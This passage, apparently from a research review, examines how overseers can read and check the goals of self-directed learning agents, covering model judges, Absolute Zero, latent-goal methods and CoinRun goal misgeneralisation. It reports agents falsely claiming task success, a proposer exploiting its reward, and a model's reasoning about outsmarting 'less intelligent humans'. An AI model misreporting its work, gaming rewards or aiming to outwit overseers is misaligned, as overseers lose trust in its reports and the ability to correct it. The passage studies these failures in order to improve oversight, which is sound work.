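
The judges often accepted the agent's own account. In one case, the user wanted the product in the second row and second column of a page. The agent opened a product in the first row and wrote that it had found the right one, and the judge accepted this. In another, the user asked the agent to buy cereal. The agent only added it to the cart, but the judge reported a purchase. Hand-written rules made the opposite error, recognising only 56% of the successful attempts.

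Newer judges do better, at least in assessing success. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) reports that, on 292 of the same attempts, 77–89% of those that language-model judges accepted were real successes, although the judges recognised only 35–65% of all successes. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) uses 931 attempts by agents operating phones. Its best judge matched the final human label 90.9% of the time, while pairs of human annotators agreed 88.4% of the time before discussing their differences.

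Results still vary a good deal with the setting and the design of the judge. *VeriCUA* (2026) reports that a judge working from images accepted between 15% and 28% of failures in three computer environments. A checker that inspected the application itself and could decline to answer accepted 8% in one of these environments and 14% in another, and left about a fifth of cases undecided. Rosset and colleagues' checker accepted only 1% of failures in one set of attempts and 8% in another, but it rejected nearly a third of the successes. This strictness probably suits an agent that trains on the verdicts, because losing some practice to false rejections does less harm than learning the wrong behaviour from false acceptances.

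Wang and colleagues found that one model tended to reject successes while another tended to accept failures. Swapping one for the other therefore changes what counts as achieving each goal in the record, even though the wording stays the same.

Judges are still worst at detecting side effects. When Lù and colleagues asked a judge based on GPT-4o mini to flag unnecessary actions that might have unintended effects, only about 7% of its warnings were correct. In *To Jev or Not to Jev*, language-model judges had F1 scores of 27–34% on this question, though very few of the attempts had side effects. An overseer who leaves a side constraint out of a goal therefore can't count on the judge to notice the damage.

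Adding more model judges may not help much. In *WorldBench* (2026), three judges agreed with one another on 94.1% of items, but all three were slightly more lenient than the human annotators. Human checks are also limited when the sample is small. In *ANCHOR* (2026), a language model that checked attempts against summarised task descriptions agreed with people on 87 of 100 cases, so the true agreement rate could plausibly be anywhere from 79% to 92%.

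People also disagree about what counts as success. Rosset and colleagues reviewed 30 attempts that AgentRewardBench's annotators had labelled successful and rejected eight under their own guidelines. They give the example of a user who asks for a table through one booking website and gets it through another. A more accurate judge can't resolve this, because the user didn't say whether the website matters.

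### OMNI: choosing tasks by how interesting they are

The criterion for choosing a goal can be as vague as the goal itself. LMA3's generator looks for goals that are "new, interesting, or creative", but its prompt doesn't define these words. *OMNI* (Zhang, Lehman and colleagues, 2023) uses interest as an explicit filter. The system first prioritises tasks by learning progress, as MAGELLAN does. A language model then predicts which of these tasks people would find interesting to learn next, and the system multiplies the sampling weight of the others by 0.001.

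The researchers deliberately leave "interesting" undefined, citing a judge's remark about obscenity, "I know it when I see it". They argue that agents exploit formulas for novelty by producing endless trivial variations.

The filter worked well in Crafter, a two-dimensional game based on Minecraft. The researchers hid 15 interesting tasks among 90 boring variations, such as collecting two pieces of wood and then three, and 1,023 tasks that the agent always failed. With OMNI the agent learned 14 of the 15 interesting tasks, compared with nine when it chose tasks by learning progress alone and three when it chose at random. OMNI also performed almost as well as a version with a perfect filter. But the researchers had decided which tasks were interesting, and repetitive tasks are easy to recognise as boring, so the result doesn't show that the filter would match people's interests in a less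 orderly setting.

Interest is also a poor guide to what an overseer would approve. Hiding an object may be more interesting than checking for the tenth time that the stove is off, but most people would rather have a household robot practise checking the stove. If OMNI's filter rejected stove checks, a record of only the tasks that passed wouldn't show this, so an engineer should log the rejected tasks as well.

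In a simulated kitchen, OMNI uses GPT-4 to propose tasks and write their success tests as code. Even when the test is code, the English description of a task can differ from what the test checks. For a comparison agent, GPT-4 translated randomly generated code into English. In one published example, the code requires a knife in a pot, but the English describes a spatula in the pot and a knife in the microwave.

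Zhang and colleagues expect any model of what is interesting to develop faults once a system optimises against it. They propose retraining the model regularly on human judgements.

### Whether readable goals are easier to correct

That proposal relies on people being able to tell the system what it got wrong, which is the main argument for human-like goals even though they are loose. Anyone can object to the goal "waste food" without knowing how the agent works. Teodorescu and colleagues write that language carries morals and values, and so could help align autotelic agents with what people want.

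Written explanations can also help people notice failures. Rosset and colleagues had annotators judge attempts on their own and then showed them the checker's verdict and reasoning. The annotators changed 16.6% of their judgements about success, nearly always from success to failure after the checker pointed out something they had missed. The percentage alone can't rule out that some annotators deferred to a confident explanation that was wrong.

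LMA3 offers more limited support. Its elaborate examples show that people can influence the agent's goals by editing a prompt, but the edit made the goals more abstract without making them safer. Nobody tested whether an instruction such as "don't waste food" would remove the unwanted behaviour. Deleting "waste food" from the dictionary would not be enough, because the same commands might remain under "put the apple in the trash can". A person correcting the agent would have to search the stored commands as well as the goal descriptions.

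## Absolute Zero: goals written as programs

An overseer of LMA3 has to guess how a language model will interpret a word such as "serve". If the goal is a program instead, running it determines whether the agent succeeded. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a language model that trains on goals of this kind. With one prompt, the model is the proposer, or goal sampler, and invents short coding exercises. With another, the same model is the solver, or policy, and tries to answer them. An earlier project, *Codeplay*, treated a game between a setter and a solver of programming puzzles as a form of autotelic learning.

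The "zero" in the name refers to the lack of exercises written by people. The models had already learned from large amounts of human text and code, but the researchers supplied only one exercise, a function that returns its input unchanged.

### Three kinds of exercise

Each exercise consists of a Python program *p*, an input *i* and the output *o* = *p*(*i*). The solver sees part of this and has to work out the rest. For example, if the program doubles every number in a list and adds up the results, the input [1, 2, 3] gives the output 12.

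| Type | What the proposer writes | What the solver receives | What counts as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deduction | A program and an input | The program and the input | The output, here 12 |
| Abduction | A program and an input | The program and the output | Any input that produces the output, so [6] is as good as [1, 2, 3] |
| Induction | Several inputs and a hint for an existing program | The hint and half of the input–output pairs | A program that also gives the right outputs for the hidden pairs |

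Before the solver sees an exercise, the training software runs the program. The program has to return something without an error, avoid forbidden modules, and give the same output on a second run. That output becomes the answer key, so neither a person nor a language model has to judge the solver's work. This removes the weakness of LMA3, where the same model both described the agent's achievements and confirmed them.

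These checks establish that an exercise works, but they provide little evidence of whether anyone would want the model to practise it. Even the safety check is limited. Zhao and colleagues give shutil, which can delete whole folders, as an example of a forbidden module, but their printed list of 15 forbidden modules omits it. They recommend that other engineers use an outside service to run the code more safely.

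### What the proposer earns

The solver attempts each new exercise eight times. If *s* is the share of attempts that succeed, the proposer's reward is:

*r* = 1 − *s* if 0 < *s* < 1, and *r* = 0 if *s* = 0 or *s* = 1.

The proposer earns 0.875 for an exercise that the solver gets right once in eight attempts, 0.5 for four successes, and 0.125 for seven. It earns nothing for an exercise that the solver always or never gets right, and loses a full point for a program that fails the checks.

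Zhao and colleagues write that exercises of moderate difficulty earn the most. Strictly, the highest reward goes to the hardest exercise that the solver manages at least once. Chance brings the formula closer to their description, because a very hard exercise will often produce no successes at all. If the solver has a probability *q* of succeeding on each attempt, the average reward is:

(1 − *q*) − (1 − *q*)⁸

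The second term is the probability that all eight attempts fail. The average reward peaks at about 0.65 when *q* is about 26% and falls to 0.29 when *q* is 5%, so over many exercises the proposer does best with those the solver gets right about one time in four.

An overseer rarely has such an exact account of what a goal sampler is trained to do. But the formula depends only on how difficult the exercise is for this solver at this moment, so an exercise about sorting names and one about cracking passwords would receive the same reward if they were equally hard for the solver.

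### Results

The researchers tested their models on standard coding and mathematics problems written by people. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 coding model improved from 56.6 to 61.6 on coding and from 23.9 to 39.1 on mathematics, which it had not practised directly. Its overall average rose from 40.2 to 50.4. The best earlier model of that size, trained on 57,000 mathematics and science problems, averaged 48.6.

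That comparison slightly favors Absolute Zero, because it started from the coding version of Qwen2.5 and the earlier model started from the general version. Absolute Zero scored 46.8 when it started from the general version. It still used no human-written exercises, which is the more interesting result.

Larger models gained more. A 3-billion-parameter coding model improved by 5.7 points overall, and a 14-billion-parameter one by 13.2. Llama 3.1 8B, a weaker model from Meta, gained only 3.2 points, while an existing method that used human-written problems improved it by 4.5.

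Training the proposer raised the score only slightly. When the researchers trained only the solver and left the proposer to follow its prompt, the general 7-billion-parameter model scored 45.4 instead of 46.8. Removing the earlier exercises that the proposer normally sees as examples lowered the score more, to 43.8.

### What later self-play systems changed

Researchers have since altered most parts of this loop. *SPADE* (2026) describes R-Zero, which trains the proposer and the solver as two separate copies of a model. R-Zero rewards the proposer when the solver is uncertain, as measured by how consistent the solver's answers are. The two copies did better than a single model, but their progress stalled after a few rounds. PasoDoble, another two-model system, draws on pretraining text and kept improving beyond that point. For an overseer, R-Zero's reward is worse than the original in one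 respect, because a solver's answers can be consistent but wrong.

*Propose, Solve, Verify* (2025) instead made the check stricter. Its solver writes programs in Rust, and formal verification software has to prove that each program meets its specification. The researchers call this a sound signal that a model cannot exploit. But the proof covers only what the specification states, so a person still has to check whether the specification describes the right thing.

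*Survive or Collapse* (2026) found that whether training collapsed depended on how much bad data leaked through the filter between the proposer and the solver. The paper also describes a system by Bailey and colleagues (2026), who added a third role after the proposer learned to exploit its reward. This role, the guide, scores each problem for relevance. It is the closest thing in these systems to an overseer who reads goals before the agent practises them, although relevance is a much narrower question than whether a goal is acceptable.

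*CompassPlay* (2026) says the original reward remains common, but replaces it with one based on how an exercise changes the solver. The new reward may define a useful exercise better, but it makes the record harder to interpret. A reader can estimate an exercise's difficulty by giving it to the solver a few times, but would need copies of the solver from before and after training to find out how the exercise changed it.

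### When the description and the program disagree

Programs usually come with names, comments and explanations in ordinary language, but their wording has no effect on what Python counts as correct. One exercise that Zhao and colleagues print shows how far the wording can diverge from what Python checks.

The proposer's explanation describes a function that arranges a jumbled list into a matrix and then retrieves the original list. The solver would have to find a list that produces the published output, a sequence of 16 numbers. But the program never copies anything from the list into the matrix. It uses only the list's length, so any list of 20 items, even 20 zeros, gives the published output.

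Someone who read only the explanation would think the exercise was about recovering a particular list, but a close reading of the program would show that it wasn't. Anyone who suspected a problem could check in seconds by running the program on 20 zeros. LMA3 has no equivalent check for "serve a meal", because asking the judge again only produces another judgment.

The comments affect training even though Python ignores them. When the researchers removed them, performance fell significantly, and they suggest that the comments gave the solver hints. Some programs also contained variables that revealed the answer. Removing these variables lowered performance too, so the researchers left them in. An exercise can therefore look difficult in the log even though its answer appears a few lines earlier.

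An exact test can also measure the wrong thing. In a side experiment, Zhao and colleagues asked the proposer to build new programs out of old ones, hoping the exercises would become harder. They discarded programs that didn't use the old ones. The model often wrote a program that called an old one and returned its result unchanged. These programs passed the filter but were no harder.

### Reward code for agents that act

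Absolute Zero's exercises all run inside a Python interpreter. *Autotelic LLM-Based Exploration for Goal-Conditioned RL* (Pourcel, Carta and colleagues, 2024) applies the same idea to an agent that acts in an open world. A language model writes each goal as the code of a reward function, guided by estimates of how difficult and how learnable the goal is. A goal-conditioned agent then trains on these goals, choosing among them by learning progress. Unlike IMAGINE's network or LMA3's judge, the goal-achievement function *R* is a program that a person can read.

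In preliminary experiments, this method produced a higher proportion of learnable goals than an adapted version of *OMNI-EPIC* (2024). That system, a successor to OMNI, uses language models to write both the environment and the reward function, such as an obstacle course and a reward for getting through it quickly. Suppose a model wrote this test for such a course:

```python
def crossed_obstacle_course(robot):
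    return robot.x > 10
```

The name mentions obstacles, but the test checks only how far the robot has moved in one direction, so a robot that walks around the obstacles passes. An overseer who sees only a list of function names will probably approve this one. Reading the second line gives them a chance of spotting the gap, but they also need the environment's code to know whether there is room to walk around the obstacles. An engineer could also run the test on recordings of unwanted behaviour, such as a robot taking the long way round, and see whether they earn a reward.

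In *Goal-Guided Efficient Exploration via Large Language Model in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a language model writes a reusable function that generates goals, and later adjusts the function's parameters. This could save an overseer a lot of reading, since one function covers a family of goals, but the log would have to include every change to the parameters.

### Reading programs at volume

Code specifies exactly what the system rewards, but a person still has to understand it, and there may be a lot of it. With the published settings, Absolute Zero's proposer makes 64 attempts at each of the three types of exercise in every training step, and a run lasts 500 steps, for a total of 96,000 proposals. About 64,000 of them are attempts at a new program, since induction exercises reuse old ones. At one minute per program, reading them all would take a person more than six months of full-time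 work.

The programs also become harder to read. Zhao and colleagues found that the programs' complexity rose during training, although they had not rewarded complexity directly. The proposer's programs were also slightly more convoluted on average than programs the solver wrote to do the same job. One would expect this from a reward for being hard to predict, and anything that makes a program confusing to the solver may well confuse a person too.

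Sorting the programs first would help. *ACES*, a generator of Python puzzles, uses a language model to label each puzzle with the skills it requires, such as string manipulation. An overseer could use such labels to pick out the few hundred programs that deal with, say, files or passwords, and read those closely. The labels, too, are descriptions that might not match the code, so the overseer would also need to check a random sample of the rest.

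*CODE-SHARP* (2026) produces goals more slowly. It grows an archive of reward programs for an agent in an extended version of Craftax. Its long run took about three days and two billion steps in the game, but included only 100 rounds of proposals and 85 rounds of revision. A small team might be able to read goals at that pace. The programs are hierarchical, though, so understanding one goal can mean reading several others.

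### The "uh-oh moment"

Someone can read, run and understand a program without knowing why the model proposed it. Zhao and colleagues published one passage that bears on this, which Llama 3.1 8B produced at step 132 of training. It calls for a "ludicrous and convoluted" Python function whose output is extremely difficult to deduce, and gives the aim as "to outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". The researchers called this an "uh-oh moment".

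The words come from the model's chain of thought, the text it writes while reasoning before it answers, and not from an exercise. Zhao and colleagues don't print the exercise that followed or state which role the model was playing, but the model was almost certainly the proposer. The proposer's prompt asks for a program whose output is difficult to predict, and describes the exercise as an I.Q. test for "a test subject". Most of the passage restates that request in more excitable language. The exercise had to be difficult for only one machine, the same model in its role as solver.

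The part about less intelligent humans goes beyond the prompt, so the passage shows that a model training on its own exercises can write down aims that nobody gave it. It is poor evidence that the model had a lasting aim of outsmarting people, or that it acted on one. The researchers report several such cases but not how often they occurred, and they don't compare the trained model with the original Llama, so the training may not be the cause. This model's reasoning was also often muddled. In another published example, while working out whether the word "cookie" begins with "code", it claims that a variable contains "codecandide". Zhao and colleagues conclude only that a system of this kind still needs oversight, even though it doesn't need people to write its exercises.

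An overseer who logged only the exercises would have missed the passage. If the model then produced a valid program, the log would show only one more convoluted function among tens of thousands. Overseers should therefore store the reasoning with each exercise, along with the prompt, the example programs and the number of successful attempts. The reasoning may not be reliable, but without it they can't tell whether the model's goal was to write a good puzzle or to fool its readers, because either goal could lead to the same program and the same reward.

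## RIG, DIAYN and Director: goals stored as vectors

Absolute Zero's programs can be confusing, but they are text that a patient person can read or run. Many other autotelic agents have latent goals, each of which exists only as a vector or an arbitrary code that a neural network learns to use. IMAGINE's policy also received its goals as numbers, but those numbers encoded a sentence that the log could keep, whereas an agent with latent goals has only the numbers to log.

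An overseer can turn the goal vectors in RIG and Director into images and see each goal before the agent reaches it. With DIAYN, the overseer can learn what a code means only by watching the agent act on it.

### RIG: a point in a space of pictures

*Visual Reinforcement Learning with Imagined Goals* (Nair, Pong and colleagues, 2018) introduces RIG, a method designed to let a robot arm practise using only a camera. The arm first moves at random and collects pictures, 10,000 for most of the simulated tasks. The engineers use these to train a variational autoencoder, a pair of networks that learn together. The encoder compresses a picture into a vector, and the decoder redraws the picture from the vector. This type of autoencoder also keeps the vectors within a region of known shape, so a vector drawn at random from that region should decode into a plausible scene.

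The goal sampler makes this random draw, and the arm then tries to bring about the scene that the vector represents. After each action it receives the reward:

*r* = −‖*e*(*s*) − *z*‖

Here *s* is the new camera image, *e*(*s*) is the encoder's vector for it, *z* is the goal vector, and ‖ ‖ is the straight-line distance between these two vectors. The reward is zero at the goal and more negative further away.

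The method worked on a real robot arm that had to push a puck to the position shown in a goal picture. After about 25,000 training steps, the arm left the puck an average of 4.5 cm from the target over 15 trials, with a standard deviation of 2.5 cm. A version of hindsight experience replay that compared raw pixels left it an average of 14.9 cm away, with a standard deviation of 5.4 cm.

An overseer can use the decoder to turn a goal vector into a picture before the arm moves. Nair and colleagues tested a reward based on these pictures, which measured the pixel-by-pixel difference between the camera image and the decoded goal. The arm learned more slowly with this reward than with one based on distances between vectors, so designers have a practical reason to reward something other than a match to the picture an overseer would see.

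The picture may also show something impossible. *Physically-Grounded Goal Imagination* (2025) points out that RIG's sampler assumes the agent can reach every encoded state from any starting point, which can produce physically implausible goals. If the decoded picture shows the puck halfway inside the arm, an overseer can tell that the arm won't achieve this. The reward instead pushes the arm towards the achievable scene with the closest vector, and the overseer can't tell which scene that is. Even IMAGINE's "grow red lamp" was easier to interpret, because it suggested what the agent would try.

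RIG continues to train the autoencoder while the arm practises, so the same vector can decode into a different picture later. An engineer who logs the vectors should also save the decoded picture with each one or keep every version of the decoder.

Hindsight relabelling also trains the arm on goals it never tried to reach. With the published settings, the arm trains on 512 stored steps for every new step it takes, and about half of those stored steps are relabelled with a goal newly drawn from the sampler's distribution. Over 25,000 new steps, that adds about 6.4 million goals. Unlike IMAGINE's substitute goals, these almost never repeat, so an overseer could only check a sample.

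### DIAYN: a number with no picture

A goal in DIAYN doesn't describe a scene at all. Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues (2018), in *Diversity is All You Need*, published the method a few months before RIG. The engineers fix the number of skills in advance, usually 50, and at the start of each episode the system draws a number from 1 to 50 at random and gives it to the policy. A second network, the discriminator, looks at each state the agent reaches and guesses which number the policy received. The reward is:

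*r* = log *q*(*z* | *s*) − log *p*(*z*)

Here *z* is the skill number, *s* is the state, *q*(*z* | *s*) is the probability the discriminator gives the correct number, and *p*(*z*) is the probability of drawing that number (1/50). With natural logarithms, the agent's reward is zero if the discriminator does no better than chance, about 3.2 if it gives the correct number a probability of one half, and about 3.9 if it is certain. The agent therefore does best by behaving in a recognisably different way for each number. A separate bonus for random actions makes the skills differ more.

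This was enough for a simulated two-legged runner to learn to run forwards and backwards, do flips and fall over. On the standard test for a one-legged hopper, some skills scored at least 1,000 points by hopping or standing for the whole episode, although the agent had never received the test's reward. Algorithms trained on that reward typically score between 1,000 and 3,000. A four-legged "ant" learned to walk in many different curves but not in a straight line.

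A goal record from DIAYN might read "17, 4, 31, 17", and only the history of training connects 17 with, say, running backwards. Eysenbach and colleagues show how arbitrary this connection is with a small mathematical example in which two skills share a square grid. One optimal solution keeps one skill in the top half and the other in the bottom half, but a left-right split is just as good. "Skill 1" could therefore mean staying in the top, bottom, left or right half.

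One remedy is to run each skill and watch it. Fifty short videos take little time to watch, and a dangerous skill does no harm in a simulator. A real robot, however, has to perform the skill before there is a video to watch. The video also may not show what earned the reward. The discriminator works from the numbers that describe the state, and Eysenbach and colleagues note that a slight difference in state can distinguish two skills without making them meaningfully different. Two backflips may look identical to a viewer even though the discriminator detects a small difference in the angle of a knee.

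An overseer can also use the discriminator to infer the code behind a behaviour. From the states recorded in a demonstration, it can estimate which skill most likely produced them. Eysenbach and colleagues used this to imitate demonstrations of standing upright, flipping and falling on the face, but failed to imitate a handstand. Across 600 trials, imitations tended to be closer when the discriminator's score was higher. An overseer could look for unwanted skills the same way, by recording in a simulator something the robot should never do and checking whether any code matches it. A low score would give some reassurance, but only about behaviour that resembles the recording.

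Engineers can also restrict the discriminator's input. When Eysenbach and colleagues gave it only the ant's centre of mass, the agent could earn its reward only by moving the body to different places, and the resulting skills were more useful for navigation. The restriction makes the codes easier to interpret, since a reader knows each number stands for some pattern of movement across the floor.

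*Weights or Skills?* (2026), a survey of robot learning, classifies DIAYN and similar methods as not open to human inspection. That is fair for the codes, but too pessimistic for the skills if an engineer can run them safely and has time to watch.

### Director: an image of the next step

Director comes closest to giving an overseer readable goals without using words. In *Deep Hierarchical Planning from Pixels*, Hafner, Lee and colleagues (2022) divided the agent into a manager network that sets goals and a worker network that tries to reach them. Both rely on a world model, a network that compresses the camera images so far into a vector of 1,024 numbers and predicts how that vector will change when the agent acts.

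Every eight steps, the manager chooses a short code with eight slots and eight options for each slot, which allows about 16.8 million combinations. Another network expands the code into a goal vector of the same kind as the world model's own. The manager's reward combines the reward for the task with a smaller bonus for reaching unfamiliar states. Director is therefore autotelic only in its intermediate goals, since people define the task. The worker, in the standard version, receives no task reward and earns only:

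*r* = (*z* · *s*) / *m*², where *m* = max(‖*z*‖, ‖*s*‖)

Here *z* is the goal vector, *s* is the world model's vector for the state just reached, and *z* · *s* is the sum of the products of their matching entries. *m* is the length of the longer vector. The reward is 1 if the vectors are identical, and it falls if they point in different directions or have different lengths. A state vector that points in the same direction as the goal vector but is half as long earns 0.5.

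The main test used four mazes in which a four-legged robot saw only through its own camera and received a reward only at the destination. Director learned to reach the destination in all four. Dreamer, an agent with a similar world model but no manager, reached it only in the smallest maze.

Director's world model learns partly by reconstructing camera images, so it can also turn the manager's goals into images. In one maze, the images show a purple wall, then the object at the destination, then the brown wall behind it. In the survival game Crafter, they show an inventory with more wood or a new pickaxe, and at nightfall a cave or small island where the agent can hide from monsters. Hafner and colleagues suggest that people could use such images to investigate failures, or to intervene if a person or program is monitoring the goals.

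A person would struggle to intervene in the maze. The robot acts 50 times a second and each goal lasts eight actions, or 0.16 seconds, so a one-minute episode contains 375 goals. A program could check every image and alert a person to the unusual ones, but it would need its own test for what counts as unusual.

The images also become less informative as the worker improves. Early in training, the manager set many intermediate goals in the maze, but later it set fewer and more distant ones because the worker could reach them without help. In Pong, the goal image shows a higher score, and the worker works out how to outplay its opponent. A household robot at this stage might have a picture of a tidy kitchen as its goal, which wouldn't show whether it intended to wash the mugs or throw them away.

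### Two goals with the same picture

Even a sharp picture of a goal can omit part of what the reward measures. When Director controls a simulated walker, the goal images show a body leaning forward with both feet off the ground. Hafner and colleagues point out that the goal vector can also contain velocities, which a still image can't show, and they think the manager's goals probably also include high forward speed.

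Suppose the mug robot describes its world with two numbers, the mug's position along the counter and its sliding speed. The decoder draws a still picture, so it uses the position and ignores the speed. Goal A is (3, 0) and goal B is (3, 4). Both decode into the same picture, a mug at position 3. The table gives the rewards under RIG's formula, the negative distance between the outcome and the goal.

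| Outcome | Position and speed | Reward under goal A | Reward under goal B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The mug stands still at position 3 | (3, 0) | 0 | −4 |
| The mug slides quickly through position 3 | (3, 4) | −4 | 0 |
| The mug slides quickly through position 5 | (5, 4) | −4.5 | −2 |

Under goal B, the robot gets more reward for sending the mug two units past the spot in the picture, perhaps off the end of the counter, than for placing it exactly there. Director's formula produces the same ranking, with a reward of 0.36 for the stationary mug, 1 for the mug sliding through position 3, and about 0.76 for the mug sliding through position 5. An overseer who sees only the picture cannot approve one goal and reject the other.

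An engineer who suspects that speed is missing from the picture can train a small network to estimate it from the goal vector, and show the estimate beside the picture. A more general check is to search for changes to the goal vector that barely alter the picture, then measure how much they alter the rewards for various outcomes. If the rewards change a lot, the picture omits something the agent is pursuing. The engineer doesn't have to guess what is missing to run this check, but someone still has to work out what the hidden difference means.

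The picture can also show details that barely affect the worker's reward. When Hafner and colleagues tried different rewards for Director's worker, straight-line distance performed much worse than formulas based on *z* · *s*. They suspect that those formulas did better because they let the worker ignore any entry of the goal vector that the manager sets to zero. The decoder still has to draw a complete scene. In one task, the worker learned to reach balloons regardless of the wall textures, which it couldn't change. An overseer might therefore reject a goal because of something in the background that the worker would never try to bring about. To improve performance, Hafner and colleagues suggest adding masks that specify which parts of the state matter. A mask would also show an overseer which parts of the picture matter.

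### Why designers do without words

Latent goals save a great deal of labelling. IMAGINE relied on its partner for descriptions and LMA3 on a language model, whereas RIG needed only camera images. RIG's goals can also cover new situations without anyone extending a vocabulary, because its autoencoder keeps learning from new camera images.

Vectors can also express fine detail. A goal picture specifies one final position for a puck, while the instruction "push the puck to the left" fits many. *Hierarchical Latent Action Model* (2026), which describes a system that learns skills from patterns of movement, argues that imitating motion is often more effective than following instructions for complex tasks such as assembling furniture.

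Goals stated in words can be more general, however. Colas and colleagues contrast image goals, which can each specify only one target state, with a sentence such as "find a red object or a wooden one", which no single image can express. The picture of a puck in RIG also shows the arm in a particular place, and the encoder may treat the arm's position as part of the goal even if nobody cares about it. *Hierarchical Latent Action Model* also says that language imposes fewer constraints, and suggests combining the two.

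Using words requires data to connect them to vectors. *Keeping JEPA World Models Plannable When Little of the Frame Moves* (2026) describes a planner that normally receives its goal as an image. To let it accept sentences, the researchers trained a small network on 40,000 simulated scenes, each with six frames and a sentence for each stage of a push. They treat the image-based planner as the "oracle", the standard that the sentence-based version is meant to match. A simulator can produce such sentences easily because it has the position of every object. In a real kitchen, a person or another model would have to describe each scene.

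The planner's goal is still a vector. The added network converts "The red object is at the green zone" into a goal vector based on the current scene. Ten planning steps later, it converts the same sentence again, and the vector may differ because the scene has changed. A log of sentences would then show one goal where the planner had two. An overseer needs both vectors, or the images nearest to them, to check whether the sentence's meaning stayed the same.

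Stating goals in words doesn't always make an agent worse at its tasks. *Latent Goal Prediction from Language for Model-Based Planning* (2026) also maps instructions into a world model's latent space. Its system, LAGO, outperformed methods that use a separate vision-language model to score progress, even when those methods could predict the effects of actions perfectly. Both approaches use language, so the result doesn't show that language works as well as a goal image. But a designer who wants readable instructions may lose less performance by translating them into the agent's own vectors than by using a separate model to score progress.

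*Grounded World Model* (2026) starts with vectors that already have some connection to language. Its world model makes predictions in the latent space of a pretrained video-language model, and a fixed network then compares each predicted future with a written goal. The encoder and this network don't change during training, so the link between vectors and words should be more stable than RIG's link between vectors and pictures. An overseer might also compare the predicted futures with a sentence that nobody set as a goal, such as "the mug is in the bin", and stop the robot if one matched closely. This would work only for dangers that the video-language model can recognise and that someone has thought to write down.

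### Captions for vectors

Another option is to leave the goals as vectors and train a second model to describe them in words. The designer keeps the advantages of latent goals, and the overseer gets a description to read. But it is hard to tell whether the description is based on the vector or is a good guess from the rest of the scene.

*Act with Intent* (2026) tests this on a robot policy that contains an "intent" vector. The researchers trained a decoder to pick out the image that matched the outcome of the robot's current behaviour, and its first choice was correct 72.6% of the time. When they replaced the intent vector with zeros, it was still correct 59.1% of the time, so the other inputs were enough for most of its success. When they substituted a vector from a different task, accuracy fell to 41.8% and the decoder's choices shifted towards that task's outcome. The vector carries information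 about what the robot is doing, but an overseer who saw only the 72.6% figure would overestimate how much the decoder gets from the vector.

The researchers also trained a decoder to describe intent in text, using about 9,900 pairs of vectors and statements. Such a decoder needs the same kind of test. If its captions hardly change when the vector is set to zero, they mostly describe the situation, and the decoder could miss an unusual goal in a familiar kitchen.

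*Describe-Then-Act* (Pappa, Romani et al., 2026) reports a higher figure for an easier question. Its system, DILLO, takes a robot policy's latent description of the current state and its planned actions. It writes a short preview, such as "The gripper goes left and forward, starting to approach the ball", and judges whether the actions will advance the task. A larger model with access to the simulator supplied the previews and verdicts for training. DILLO's verdicts were correct 91.4% of the time, and using them to choose among five candidate plans raised success rates by an average of 9.3 percentage points.

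These previews describe the next few movements, not the goal behind them. The verdict also concerns progress, so a robot moving efficiently towards a harmful goal would be judged favourably. If DILLO rejects every candidate, the robot carries out one of them anyway so that it never stalls. That may be sensible for a robot opening a drawer, but a safety system should be able to stop. Speed is a smaller problem. DILLO's cycle of checking and correction takes 0.26 seconds, which is fast for a language model but longer than the 0.16 seconds that each of Director's goals lasts in the maze.

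Systems with a small set of skills can label them with something simpler than full captions. *Dual-Process Atomic Skill Learning* (2026) uses word clouds to show which words go with each of 14 skill codes that a robot arm learned. Word clouds would make a log of skill codes much easier to read, but they only show associations. A skill that usually accompanies "drawer" and "close" could still do something else in an important case.

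Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, developed a more general tool for language models by training some to answer questions about the internal vectors of others. In auditing tests, these oracles matched or exceeded the best existing methods for interpreting a model's internals. An overseer could in principle ask an oracle what a model is trying to do, but would need to know when to believe the answer. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) found that an oracle's stated confidence gives almost no information about whether its answer is right.

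People are not much better at judging their own understanding. In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (2025), 100 participants tried to identify the goal of an agent playing Ms. Pacman from explanations of its decisions. Their confidence was only weakly related to their accuracy, and many were highly overconfident. Asking overseers whether a caption is clear is therefore a poor test of it. A better test is to have them predict what the agent will do and count how often they are right.

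If the system allows it, an engineer can also test a caption by activating the vector and watching what the agent does. *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (2025) did this with a simulated ant in a world of coloured pads. The researchers switched on a latent code they had identified as "go to blue" at different moments and in different situations, and the ant headed for the blue pad each time. This is stronger evidence for a caption than any similarity score, but "go to blue" is easy to test. To test a code captioned "tidy the kitchen", someone would first have to decide which kitchens to try it in and what the robot must leave alone.

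## CoinRun and language-conditioned robots: policies that pursue something else

Seeing the simulated ant head for the blue pad gave researchers direct evidence of what one latent code did. A written goal needs the same kind of evidence, because a policy affected by goal misgeneralisation can perform flawlessly throughout training. The standard demonstration comes from the video game CoinRun.

### A coin in the wrong place

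CoinRun is a simple game for measuring how well agents handle levels they have never seen. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes a character that starts at the far left of a level and must reach a single coin at the far right without touching the obstacles in between, some of which move. Touching an obstacle kills the character, and the coin is the only source of reward.

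*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) describes agents trained on 100,000 generated CoinRun levels for 200 million time steps. The coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall, and the agents learned to reach it competently. In the test levels, the researchers put the coin in random accessible places. The agents still avoided the obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end of the level.

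The reward was correct throughout. In training, an agent that heads for the coin and one that just heads right earn the same reward, and heading right is apparently easier to learn.

A success rate can hide this. In a later version of the experiment, described in *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent collected the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, but a baseline that only cycled at random between three ways of moving right collected it in 55.50%, because the coin often lies on the way. The paper suggests that the trained agent's small advantage may come only from avoiding monsters and lava. Langosco and colleagues similarly counted how often an agent would miss a coin it couldn't see. Their agents missed the visible coin less often, so they may not have been completely indifferent to it.

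When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the agents became much more likely to go for it in the test, and more randomisation helped further. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents trained with the coin anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level could find it anywhere. Langosco and colleagues also trained agents in mazes where the cheese was always in the top right corner, and these agents went to the corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. Varying the cheese's position within a region around the corner helped, but the agents kept relying on location until the region was quite large. An engineer therefore can't assume that randomising 2% of training levels will be enough for another task.

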